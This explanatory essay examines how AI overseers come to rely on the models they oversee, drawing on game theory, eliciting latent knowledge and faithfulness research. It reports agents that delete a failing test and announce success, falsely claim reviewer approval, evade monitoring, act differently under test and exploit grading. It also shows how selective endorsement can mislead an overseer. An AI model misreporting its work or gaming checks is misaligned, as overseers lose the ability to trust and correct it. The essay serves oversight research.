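# Overseeing an AI system when most of what the overseers know comes from that system

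## How overseers come to depend on the model they oversee

Overseeing an AI model means judging how it behaves and acting on that judgement by approving or rejecting its work, retraining it or stopping it. The overseer is the person or group with that power. An overseer has to know what the model did and, often, why. More and more of that knowledge now comes from the model itself, through its explanations, its summaries of its own work, or inspection tools that run on the same model or a closely related one.

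Different people oversee a model at different stages. During training, raters (often paid contractors) grade its answers. Before release, researchers at the company and at outside institutes test it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior. Once it is in use, engineers review its work, and monitoring teams watch for harmful actions, usually with the help of automated tools.

Developers use the raters' grades in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a second model to predict what raters will prefer, then adjust the main model until its answers score well on that prediction. So RLHF rewards whatever looks good to a rater. This is nearly the same as rewarding correct answers when the question is about the capital of France, but it may not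 be when the request is for a change to a large codebase.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let supervisors judge models more capable than they are, usually with AI help. Debate between two AIs is one proposal. A much simpler one is to let people question the model, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The researchers picked exam and reading questions on which they expected a chat model to beat ordinary people but still make frequent mistakes. The participants acted as judges, the term for the humans or weaker models that decide whether an answer is right, in an experiment or in training. With the model's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

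That is encouraging, but the results come from only eight people, and Bowman and colleagues had an answer key, so they could check afterwards where the model had misled someone. Real overseers mostly don't have one, for example when an engineer approves a new piece of training code.

### Too much to read

Early work on scalable oversight focused on output too difficult for people to judge. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human overseers long before its difficulty does, and figures from inside the laboratories support them. Much of the volume comes from agents, models that carry out many-step tasks on their own, running commands and editing files. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was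 using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If all the staff spent the whole day watching one agent each, they would still miss about two thirds of that work.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic had published, describes how the company monitors its agents, which made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. One automated system checks actions before they run, and it blocked roughly one in 47,000. Another checks finished transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents did, and flags about 100,000 a week. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

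Overseers have other problems besides a lack of time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the reasoning text, plans, tool choices and exchanges between components that an overseer would have to follow. All of it is dense and fast, and some of it disappears before anyone looks. Many agents also ask for permission so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve, though formally there is still a human in the loop.

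### A loop in five steps

Oversight of a working model runs in a circle.

1. The model acts: it answers a question, edits code or runs an experiment.
2. Someone or something produces an account of the action.
3. The overseer forms a belief about the action from that account.
4. The overseer approves or rejects.
5. The decision shapes the next model, through the examples it trains on, the rewards it receives or the choice of which version to keep.

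Who writes the account in step two matters a great deal, because a model that writes it supplies both the work being judged and the evidence for judging it. If a colleague reads the raw record and describes it instead, the overseer relies on a description that the model did not help to word.

Step five makes this worse over time. Suppose the overseer approves faulty work because the account of it read well. This false acceptance rewards both the faulty work and the persuasive account. Mitchell and colleagues warn of such a feedback loop, in which poor oversight enters training and training then reinforces it. They present it as a risk that follows from how developers use human feedback, but they do not measure how large it is.

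An independent channel would end the overseers' circular dependence on the model. Such a channel is a source of evidence about the model that the model neither writes nor selects, and that does not share the model's errors. The last condition is easy to forget, and it matters most when the overseers' tools are themselves AI.

### Three ways the model becomes the teacher

An engineer might leave an agent to convert a project's old tests to a new format overnight. (Tests are small programs that check whether the main program still works.) By morning, the agent has changed forty files and every test passes, but it has deleted one test that it could not convert.

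The engineer notices that a file has shrunk and asks why. The agent replies that it removed redundant code. This is a self-explanation, a model's own statement of why it gave an answer or took an action. A self-explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the behaviour, and this one may or may not be. The engineer at least knew what to ask, and can still open the file.

More likely, the engineer never asks, because the agent has left a tidy summary saying that the tests were converted, the settings were migrated and everything passes. Here the model only chooses what to mention, without explaining anything. Every sentence in the summary could be true, and the engineer would still not know about the deleted test or that there was anything to ask about. Because a deleted test cannot fail, the passing results don't reveal the deletion either.

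A careful engineer might distrust the summary and run a review tool over the whole change. If the tool runs on the same model as the agent, or on a sibling with similar training, it may classify the deletion as harmless for the same reason the agent did. Two sources have correlated errors when they tend to go wrong on the same cases, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a tool for a related problem, reading the very long transcripts that agents produce. AISI's *Transect* (2026) acknowledges that language models can help to sort and interpret these transcripts but that their judgements "can be wrong or misleading". The tool is meant to let reviewers who have the time check an interpretation against the transcript passages behind it.

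*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions by Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce, includes a case almost exactly like the deleted test. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then announced in its closing message that the integration tests had been converted, with a green tick. Severe misrepresentation of success turned up in around 2% of sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring in around another 2%. Most sessions had neither. But at that rate, an engineer who hands over fifty jobs a month should expect about one badly misleading report, and it will probably look like the other forty-nine. Some agents also falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work, so even the report of an independent check came from the agent being checked.

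Experienced people make this mistake too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on professional developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts are sensible for a busy person, but neither works for the overnight change.

### How far the dependence had gone by 2026

The best-documented figure concerns code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The count covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. It leaves out scripts and experimental code, which is why the company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic,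 OpenAI and Google. Their figures for OpenAI and Google rely on statements by executives Greg Brockman and Sundar Pichai, respectively, and such statements rarely include a counting method.

Who writes the code is a weak guide to who understands it, since an engineer can direct and review work without typing any of it. A second figure comes closer. The 26% that Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported for the news site Engadget goes back to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It is the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "led" in August 2026. In February the share had been under 1%. To lead, on the scale Anthropic borrowed from the research group Epoch AI, means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a human supervises, corrects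 and approves. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, nothing in that definition requires the human to understand the result. (Their remedy, the comprehension audit, has the responsible people explain their work to an auditor without AI help.)

According to IT之家, Anthropic got the 26% by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, having Claude investigate how staff and AI had carried them out, and having a separate Claude grade the degree of automation. The best public measure of how much Anthropic relies on Claude therefore depends on Claude's own work. The company's success rates for coding sessions also come from a Claude judge, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier for the same purpose.

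The numbers could still be right, and in one case Anthropic checked for bias. A Claude judge compared the next step Claude proposed in a research session with the step a human researcher took. At 129 moments where the human was about to take a detour, the judge rated the proposal from Anthropic's best model higher 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the human's choice had been strong, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time. If the judge had simply favoured Claude's proposals, the rate would not have dropped so far, but the check could miss smaller or subtler biases.

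Outsiders have trouble settling such matters. The evaluation group METR received high-level access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers.

Staff accounts of their own work are less exact and in some ways more telling. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that when models drive the research, the people involved are losing both "the ability and the will" to make it truly their own. In the passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Selsam describes colleagues as "rapidly increasing their dependence on the models even to perceive the world", and admits to barely looking at raw code any more. Another OpenAI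 researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first one produced. roon estimates that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An employee in Anthropic's account describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

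These accounts come from three people, and Selsam was arguing for alarm, but less dramatic evidence from OpenAI points the same way. Several teams there used to hold office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments to a human expert. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026, that one team stopped holding sessions entirely, and that traffic dropped in a main internal help channel. The company considers this the removal of a bottleneck, and it probably is, but it also gives people fewer chances to learn from each other how the system works.

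The dependence is far from total. More than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and people still choose the research priorities and decide what to scale or deploy. Some of the reliance is also clearly useful. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes, and a review of past claude.ai incidents suggested that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, which skilled engineers had missed. Overseers who refused all AI help would catch fewer errors of that kind.

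### What could make oversight harder

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on a literature review, AISI's own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-profit groups. It reports that existing oversight methods largely work well on existing systems. However, they rely on properties that are not guaranteed to last, and newer methods are not yet mature enough to replace them.

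The institute sorts the methods by what overseers examine: a model's internal activations (the numbers inside it as it computes), its chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a problem), its actions in the outside world, or the messages that AI systems send each other. Models write both the chain of thought and the messages. Reading these is often revealing, as the agent that noted its own deleted test shows, but overseers who do so still rely on what the model wrote.

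AISI counts more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. Frontier models already recognise increasingly often when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Oversight could also degrade if new designs let models reason entirely in internal states, without readable text. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant and whether monitoring only a model's actions can prevent harm. They also disagreed about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave reveal anything about how it behaves in real use, and whether a model trained to be open with its overseers stays open in real use. Some of the degradation could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on.

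AISI has since followed up its expert interviews, which are weak evidence, with its own testing of models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected when it published the interview study in May. The monitor is also usually no longer a person. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical.

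### Why an account can be wrong

The agent that deleted a test and reported a clean conversion could have done so for different reasons. It may have made an honest error and lost track of the deletion during a long night's work. It may have written its report to please, without aiming to create a false belief, because lists of finished items earned more approval in training than admissions of mistakes. Or it may have deliberately left out the deletion to keep the engineer from discovering it.

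The evidence for the three is uneven. Nobody disputes that honest errors happen. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that invent tools that don't exist or misreport what real ones returned. They also cite findings that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, so training on human approval can push models towards flattery. As for deliberate misleading, Selsam fears in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models may already be close to slanting their advice on AI safety, perhaps because of preferences about how future models will be trained, but offers no measurement of this. Zhang's published case falls somewhere in between. Forgetting is a poor explanation, because the agent mentions the removed test in its reasoning just before leaving it out of its summary, but the transcript can't show whether it did so from habit or intent.

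An engineer would want to know why a model's account is wrong, because each cause needs a different defence. Honest mistakes can occur almost anywhere, and a second reader with different blind spots will catch many of them. An account shaped to please goes wrong where the overseer is easiest to impress, so the overseer's feeling convinced is weak evidence that the account is right. A model that misleads on purpose would put falsehoods where nobody seemed likely to check, and asking it for a fuller explanation would only produce more of the same false account.

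## What a report from the overseen model can prove

The engineer whose agent worked overnight has a short summary in which the agent reports that it converted the tests and everything passes. How much the summary proves depends on what the agent would have written if the work had gone wrong. If the agent would write the same summary either way, the summary is no evidence that the work succeeded, even when it is true.

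Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds of sound work after the report = odds before the report × P(report | sound) ÷ P(report | unsound)

Here P(report | sound) is the probability that the model would give this report if the work were sound, and P(report | unsound) is the probability that it would give the same report if the work were unsound. If both are 1, the report doesn't change the odds that the work is sound. If the model gives the report after every sound job but after only one in ten unsound jobs, the odds rise tenfold. The report's length and polish aren't in the formula, so a detailed explanation proves more than a brief one only if it is harder to produce when the work is unsound.

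The bottom of the fraction is hard to fill in because the overseer has to know what the model writes when its work is bad. The overseer can't learn this from the reports alone, because bad work with a good report looks just like good work.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that people can send without expense or penalty, whether or not they are true. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that such talk generally works well and the view that nobody should ever believe it. How much information it conveys depends on how far the sender's and receiver's interests diverge. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will reveal only a rough range in which the truth lies.

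Suppose an agent knows the quality of its work, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The overseer wants to rate the work correctly, but the agent does best when the rating is 0.12 too high. If the overseer believed the exact figures the agent reported, the agent would add 0.12 to each. An overseer who knew this would subtract 0.12, the agent would add more, and soon the overseer could learn nothing from the figures.

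Two rough grades can still work, "poor" for anything below 0.26 and "good" for the rest. The overseer rates the work at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.13 for "poor" and 0.63 for "good". An agent whose work is worth exactly 0.26 would like a rating of 0.38, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching grades. Agents with better or worse work do best by giving the true grade. According to *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), N grades can work with a bias of b only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows seven grades. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which is no more informative than no report.

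The problem is worse when a model gains from approval regardless of the quality of its work. Any wording that won approval would soon appear in every report, so the overseer would learn nothing from it.

### Persuading an overseer who knows the policy

A reporter can do much better if it commits in advance to a reporting policy that the overseer knows. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion*, and their central example applies here with the same numbers.

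Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are sound, and the overseer approves an output if it seems at least 50% likely to be sound. Without a report, the overseer would reject everything. Now suppose that out of every 100 outputs, the model endorses all 30 sound ones and 30 of the 70 unsound ones. An endorsed output is then 50% likely to be sound, just enough for approval. The overseer approves 60 outputs, half of them unsound, despite knowing exactly what the model's policy is. It makes the right decision on 70 of the 100 outputs, the same number as if it had rejected everything.

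An agent can mislead its overseers without lying. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full results to the court. The prosecutor can persuade only through the choice of investigation. An agent that picks its own tests is in the same position. It could choose tests that every sound output and three sevenths of the unsound ones pass, report every result truthfully, and still get 30 of 70 unsound outputs through.

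In the example, the model withholds its endorsement only from unsound work, so the overseer can fully trust a report of failure, but a report of success is right only half the time. If the overseer insisted on 90% confidence before accepting an output, the model could endorse only one in 21 unsound outputs, and false acceptances would fall from 30 in 100 outputs to about 3. But this works only if the overseer knows the model's policy for endorsing outputs. An overseer who mistook the model for an honest reporter, when in fact it endorsed everything, would approve all 70 unsound outputs.

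Researchers disagree about which theory suits language models. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) favours Bayesian persuasion, on the grounds that RLHF shapes a model's whole way of writing towards text that raters reward. Hasani Balyani and colleagues favour cheap talk, because a model writes after seeing the case and can't commit to a policy that outsiders have verified. Both are partly right, because training settles a policy before the model writes any particular report, but the overseer seldom knows what that policy is. Both theories assume that the receiver understands the sender's strategy, so a real overseer may do worse than either predicts. Both can also apply to a model that isn't scheming, since training for approval could produce the same policy that a scheming model would choose.

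Reporting on many outputs at once does not necessarily help the overseer. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a person guessing a list of yes-or-no facts with advice from an AI that benefits from every "yes". If the facts are unrelated, the AI's best policy leaves the person no better off than guessing alone. If they are related, advice on one fact can carry information about others, and the person may gain something. Yachbes and Tardos prove that this gain can't exceed 50%, and they give a six-fact example where it reaches about 26%.

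### A test and a copy

Suppose the overseer now has a test that the model can't influence. Sound outputs always pass it, and unsound ones pass 20% of the time. The model can adapt, and its best response is to endorse everything, because an output that passes is 68% likely to be sound (30 out of 44) before anyone reads the report. Even so, unsound approvals fall from 30% of all outputs to 14%.

If the overseer gets a second AI report instead, and it merely copies the first, nothing changes.

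| What the overseer has | Approved | Approved but unsound | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| The model's report | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| The report and a copy of it | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| The report and an independent test | 44% | 14% | 86% |

A poor test can be as useless as a copy. If half of the unsound outputs passed the test, the model could endorse six sevenths of the unsound work instead of three sevenths. An output that passed and was endorsed would again be 50% likely to be sound, and 30 bad outputs in 100 would still get through. When the model can adapt like this, a test reduces false acceptances only if it stops more than four sevenths of unsound work.

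*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) proves the point about copies in general terms. When two sources agree on a claim, their combined evidence is the first source's likelihood ratio multiplied by a second ratio. This second ratio is the probability that the second source agrees with the first when the claim is true, divided by the probability that it agrees when the claim is false. The second ratio is 1 for a source that always agrees with the first. It is also 1 for a source that agrees 80% of the time whether the first is right or wrong. A second AI reviewer is therefore useful only if it disagrees with the model more often when the model is wrong, and how much it adds depends on how far their errors overlap.

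Several AIs with different aims may do better than copies of one model. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a person who consults several strategic AIs, none of which fully shares the person's goals. As Yachbes and Tardos summarise the result, the person can do about as well as with a perfectly aligned AI if the person's interests are close to some weighted mix of the AIs' interests. Copies of one model all have the same interests, so a mix of them is no closer to the person's interests than a single copy is.

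### When the expert is also the teacher

Goldman's main question was how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice's own opinions about the subject, if any, aren't good enough to test the experts against. An overseer who has learned a codebase from a model's summaries does have opinions to test the model against, but because they came from the model, the test only shows whether the model is consistent.

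Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice can use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Some of these are no longer usable if the novice learned the subject from the expert being judged.

Arguments lose much of their value as evidence when they come from a single model. Many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. A novice who hears two experts debate can still notice that only one of them answers every objection, but a lone model has no opponent to compare it with. Goldman also counts quick, smooth replies as a weak sign of mastery, but warns that well-coached witnesses give them too. Language models reply this way about nearly everything, so their fluency is little evidence that they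 have mastered a subject.

Agreement from other experts adds no evidence if they merely repeat what the same teacher told them. Credentials depend on other experts' judgement, so they become weaker evidence in the same way, for example when one Claude model grades another's work.

Evidence about a source's interests is more reliable. Goldman cites a review of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. A reader can discount the company studies without knowing any oncology. Likewise, an overseer can find out from the developer what a model's training rewarded, without asking the model. The overseer can then tell which way the model's reports are likely to be slanted, but not which of them are wrong.

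Track records hold up best, and Goldman thinks they may be the novice's best evidence in any case. It takes an astronomer to predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Some of a model's claims can be checked in the same way. If an agent reports that the new system will cope with Monday's traffic, the engineer will know by Monday evening whether it did. The engineer can't check the claim that the agent removed a file because it was redundant in this way. Even if the engineer learns that the file mattered, the agent's reason can't be observed, so researchers who measure the faithfulness of self-explanations have to build experiments in which they control the cause of the model's behavior.

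### What a human would have believed

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why it is difficult to train a model to report whatever it knows. They use "latent knowledge" to mean what a model has worked out about the world but doesn't show in its outputs.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. The AI considers sequences of actions, predicts the camera footage each would produce, and picks one whose predicted footage people like. Some sequences would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the tampering would happen. So the developers add a reporter, a component that uses the AI's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond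 is still there. They train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. People believe the truth in the training cases, so both reporters give identical answers, and training does not select for the translator over the simulator. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when the overseer most needs the correct answer. If the people who labelled the training cases made mistakes, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

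One remedy is to have other AIs help people understand harder cases, and then train the reporter on the improved labels. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are completely honest, and find that the remedy can still fail. The reporter could simulate what a well-assisted person would believe. Training may also discover facts about the world using fewer resources than any process would need to explain them to people. They compare this to protein folding, where a model that predicts how a protein folds could take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why. If the vault's AI exploited a fact that would take too many resources to explain, even a reporter that simulated the best-assisted person would say the diamond was safe.

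This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since turned its core into theorems. One is that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that a model can learn, any model that performs optimally by the evaluator's standard will report the evaluator's beliefs instead of its own. Another is that even if the evaluator never errs in training, training that depends only on the model's behaviour can't guarantee an honest model if the evaluator would err in some other situation.

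The theorem about perfect feedback is less pessimistic than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such training can't guarantee an honest model, but the training might still produce one most of the time. The theorem doesn't cover methods that look inside the model or have some other way to favour honest models over equally capable simulators. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which probably makes the problem easier than it really is.

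*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and then asking it to answer as if to an ideal evaluator. The model is meant to extrapolate to true answers, but it might extrapolate only to answers that would satisfy a slightly sharper human.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second, honest persona that its developers can switch on to comment on its behaviour. On a test model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit its grading, this persona detected the hidden tricks with 96% accuracy. It often listed them when simply asked to talk about itself. The paper acknowledges that some of the accuracy probably comes from shortcuts. The result is encouraging, but the researchers could measure the accuracy only because they already knew which tricks the model had been trained to use.

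### What could make a report credible

Senders who deal repeatedly with the same receiver have more to lose by misleading it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites economic research in which reliable histories, extended conversation, reputation and repeated interaction can all make cheap talk believable. Checking even a short track record can expose frequent deception. Half of the endorsements in the persuasion example are wrong, so ten checked at random would all be sound only once in 1,024 tries. Rare deception is much harder to catch. If one report in fifty is badly misleading, roughly the rate Zhang and colleagues found for severe misrepresentation in coding sessions, an overseer who checked fifty reports would have a 36% chance of finding none.

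The checks also have to compare reports with outcomes. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), a misaligned AI sends the same overall mix of messages as an aligned one. In the running example, an honest model endorses 30% of outputs. A dishonest model could also endorse 30% but choose the wrong ones, so overseers could not detect it by counting endorsements.

Repeated dealings can also discourage a model from lying if a lie makes it less trusted later and its rewards depend on that trust. Developers can tie rewards to trust by checking reports at random and training on the results, but a model that could tell checks from real use could be truthful only when checked. A deceptive model could also build a good reputation with truthful reports, then exploit it when a lie matters most.

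Overseers need less trust in a sender whose claims they can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but not lie. Under verifiable disclosure, the receiver can treat silence as bad news. Suppose the engineer requires every summary to state how many tests existed before and after the job, and compares the figures with the project's version history. An agent that deleted nothing would have no reason to withhold the figures, so omitting them would suggest that it had deleted tests.

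Fixed habits can spoil this inference. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports that when claims can't be verified, more information gets through if the sender can commit in advance to a reporting rule, but when claims can be verified, less does. If a model leaves out the test count after good and bad jobs alike, the engineer can't learn anything from the omission. The engineer can adopt a fixed rule too, and refuse to approve any job without a count, but first has to realize that tests could disappear. Even then, no such rule will let the engineer check the model's reasons.

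Finally, the model might be honest. Current models do seem more forthcoming than pure self-interest would predict. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight of them play the sender in the Crawford and Sobel game and told them the true number and their own bias. The models mostly announced the true number plus the bias, so anyone who knew the bias could work out the true number. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Several could play strategically when the researchers told them how many grades the theory allows, so their openness wasn't simply due to a lack of skill. This is encouraging, but the simulated receiver could undo the exaggeration because the researchers had calibrated it on the true numbers, which overseers usually don't have.

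A model's honesty would be very useful to an overseer who could be sure of it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies the case where the audience can't be sure a report is honest. In its example, a central bank sometimes issues its official report and sometimes issues whatever a political leader wants, and investors don't know which. Suppose an overseer is 80% sure that a model endorses only sound outputs, and thinks that otherwise it endorses everything. An endorsed output is then 68% likely to be sound, and the expected rate of false acceptance is 14%. Both figures are the same as for the independent test.

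The risk is distributed very differently, though. The test regularly lets through a small number of bad outputs, whereas trusting the model lets through either none or all 70 in every 100. The 80% must also be based on something other than the model's assurance that it is honest, since a dishonest model would give the same assurance.

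## How well models explain their own behaviour

If the model is honest, it may be the best teacher of its own behaviour available to an overseer, because it did the work it is describing and can keep answering questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues for using it that way. Interpretability research tries to work out what models do and why, mostly by studying them without their participation. In agentic interpretability, the model takes part. Over a long conversation, it keeps track of what the user knows and where the user is confused, and uses this to choose what to explain next, sometimes before the user asks. The user should then understand the model better.

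Kim and colleagues imagine a chess-playing language model that works out that a student understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, and sets puzzles to match. Similarly, the engineer's overnight agent might remember that this engineer had never worked with the settings system and explain that part first. Kim and colleagues want people to start this work now, while models are still largely cooperative and people can still understand most of what they know.

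Kim and colleagues say plainly that their proposal has serious limits because it relies on a cooperative model. A conversation with a model that is deceiving its users may miss important behaviour, so for high-stakes work such as auditing a model for hidden goals, they prefer methods that inspect its internals. Overseers have a further reason to worry, because a detailed picture of the user would be just as useful to a dishonest model. A teacher who knows exactly what a student doesn't understand also knows which omissions the student won't notice.

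Kim and colleagues suggest altering a model's internals while it explains itself, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. This might make deception harder because the model would have to keep its explanation consistent with evidence it doesn't control. They report no experiment on this idea.

It is also hard to tell whether the teaching works. The learner's replies steer the lesson, so they are part of the method, and no two learners get the same lesson. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop" evaluation. They recommend measuring something practical at the end, such as whether people debug a model faster.

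### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

One study did test what people had learned from a machine, using problems they had not seen before. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays at a superhuman level. AlphaZero can't talk, so the researchers looked for concepts in its internal activity. They searched for patterns in the network that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it had considered and rejected. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and a second AI could learn it from examples. They then turned each remaining pattern into a set of chess puzzles.

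Four top grandmasters tried some puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. Each player faced only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the gains amount to five, three, two and one extra puzzles solved. The study had no comparison group that did not see AlphaZero's solutions, and the final puzzles may have been easier.

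A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is close to the right test for an overseer, even if the players were just learning to imitate the machine, because someone who can predict a model's choice in a new position has understood something about the model.

The teaching didn't always work. One player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about valuing space over material but not in a later puzzle on the same concept. Players often wrote AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted strategies they already knew.

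AlphaZero supplied the solutions, but the researchers picked the concepts and the examples. The study is therefore better evidence that people can learn from a model's internals than that they can trust the information a model selects for them.

### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

Nobody can observe a model's true reasons, so researchers test whether its explanations help an observer predict its other answers. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease, and its explanation gives the patient's age as the main reason. An observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. If the model gives the same answer, its explanation was misleading. Researchers call this test counterfactual simulatability, because it uses counterfactuals, which are slightly changed versions of the original question.

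Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the test in this way:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question.
3. A predictor sees the original question and answer, without the explanation, and guesses how the model will answer the similar question.
4. The predictor guesses again with the explanation.
5. The model answers the similar question, and the researchers score both guesses.

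The second guess has to beat the first, because a predictor can often do well without any explanation by assuming that the model will repeat itself. Mayne and colleagues' measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they cut its errors by a third, so the NSG is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. The same ten-point rise from 50% to 60% would give an NSG of only 20%, because there were more errors to remove. An NSG of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative one means they made predictions worse.

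Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, including medical records, employee profiles, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Every question had two possible answers, and the questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Five models, some of them also among the 18, made the predictions.

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with NSGs from 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so the worked example above is close to the best result. No one can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently, but inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have given an NSG of 78%, compared with the 36% achieved with its explanations.

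The researchers then swapped each explanation for one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access, meaning information about their own workings that an outside observer lacks.

The advantage was small, though, at between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The difference was largest in the GPT-5 family, where the models' own explanations achieved 35.9% and outsiders' explanations 31.7%. A model with no inside knowledge, explaining another model's answer, provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. An overseer who wanted help with predictions like these could get most of it without asking the overseen model.

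### When all the predictors are wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 5 to 15% of cases. The smallest models were at the top of that range, and the frontier models they tested were at around 6 to 9%.

In one of the clearest examples, researchers gave GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the sexes. Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected the car to stay on course again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

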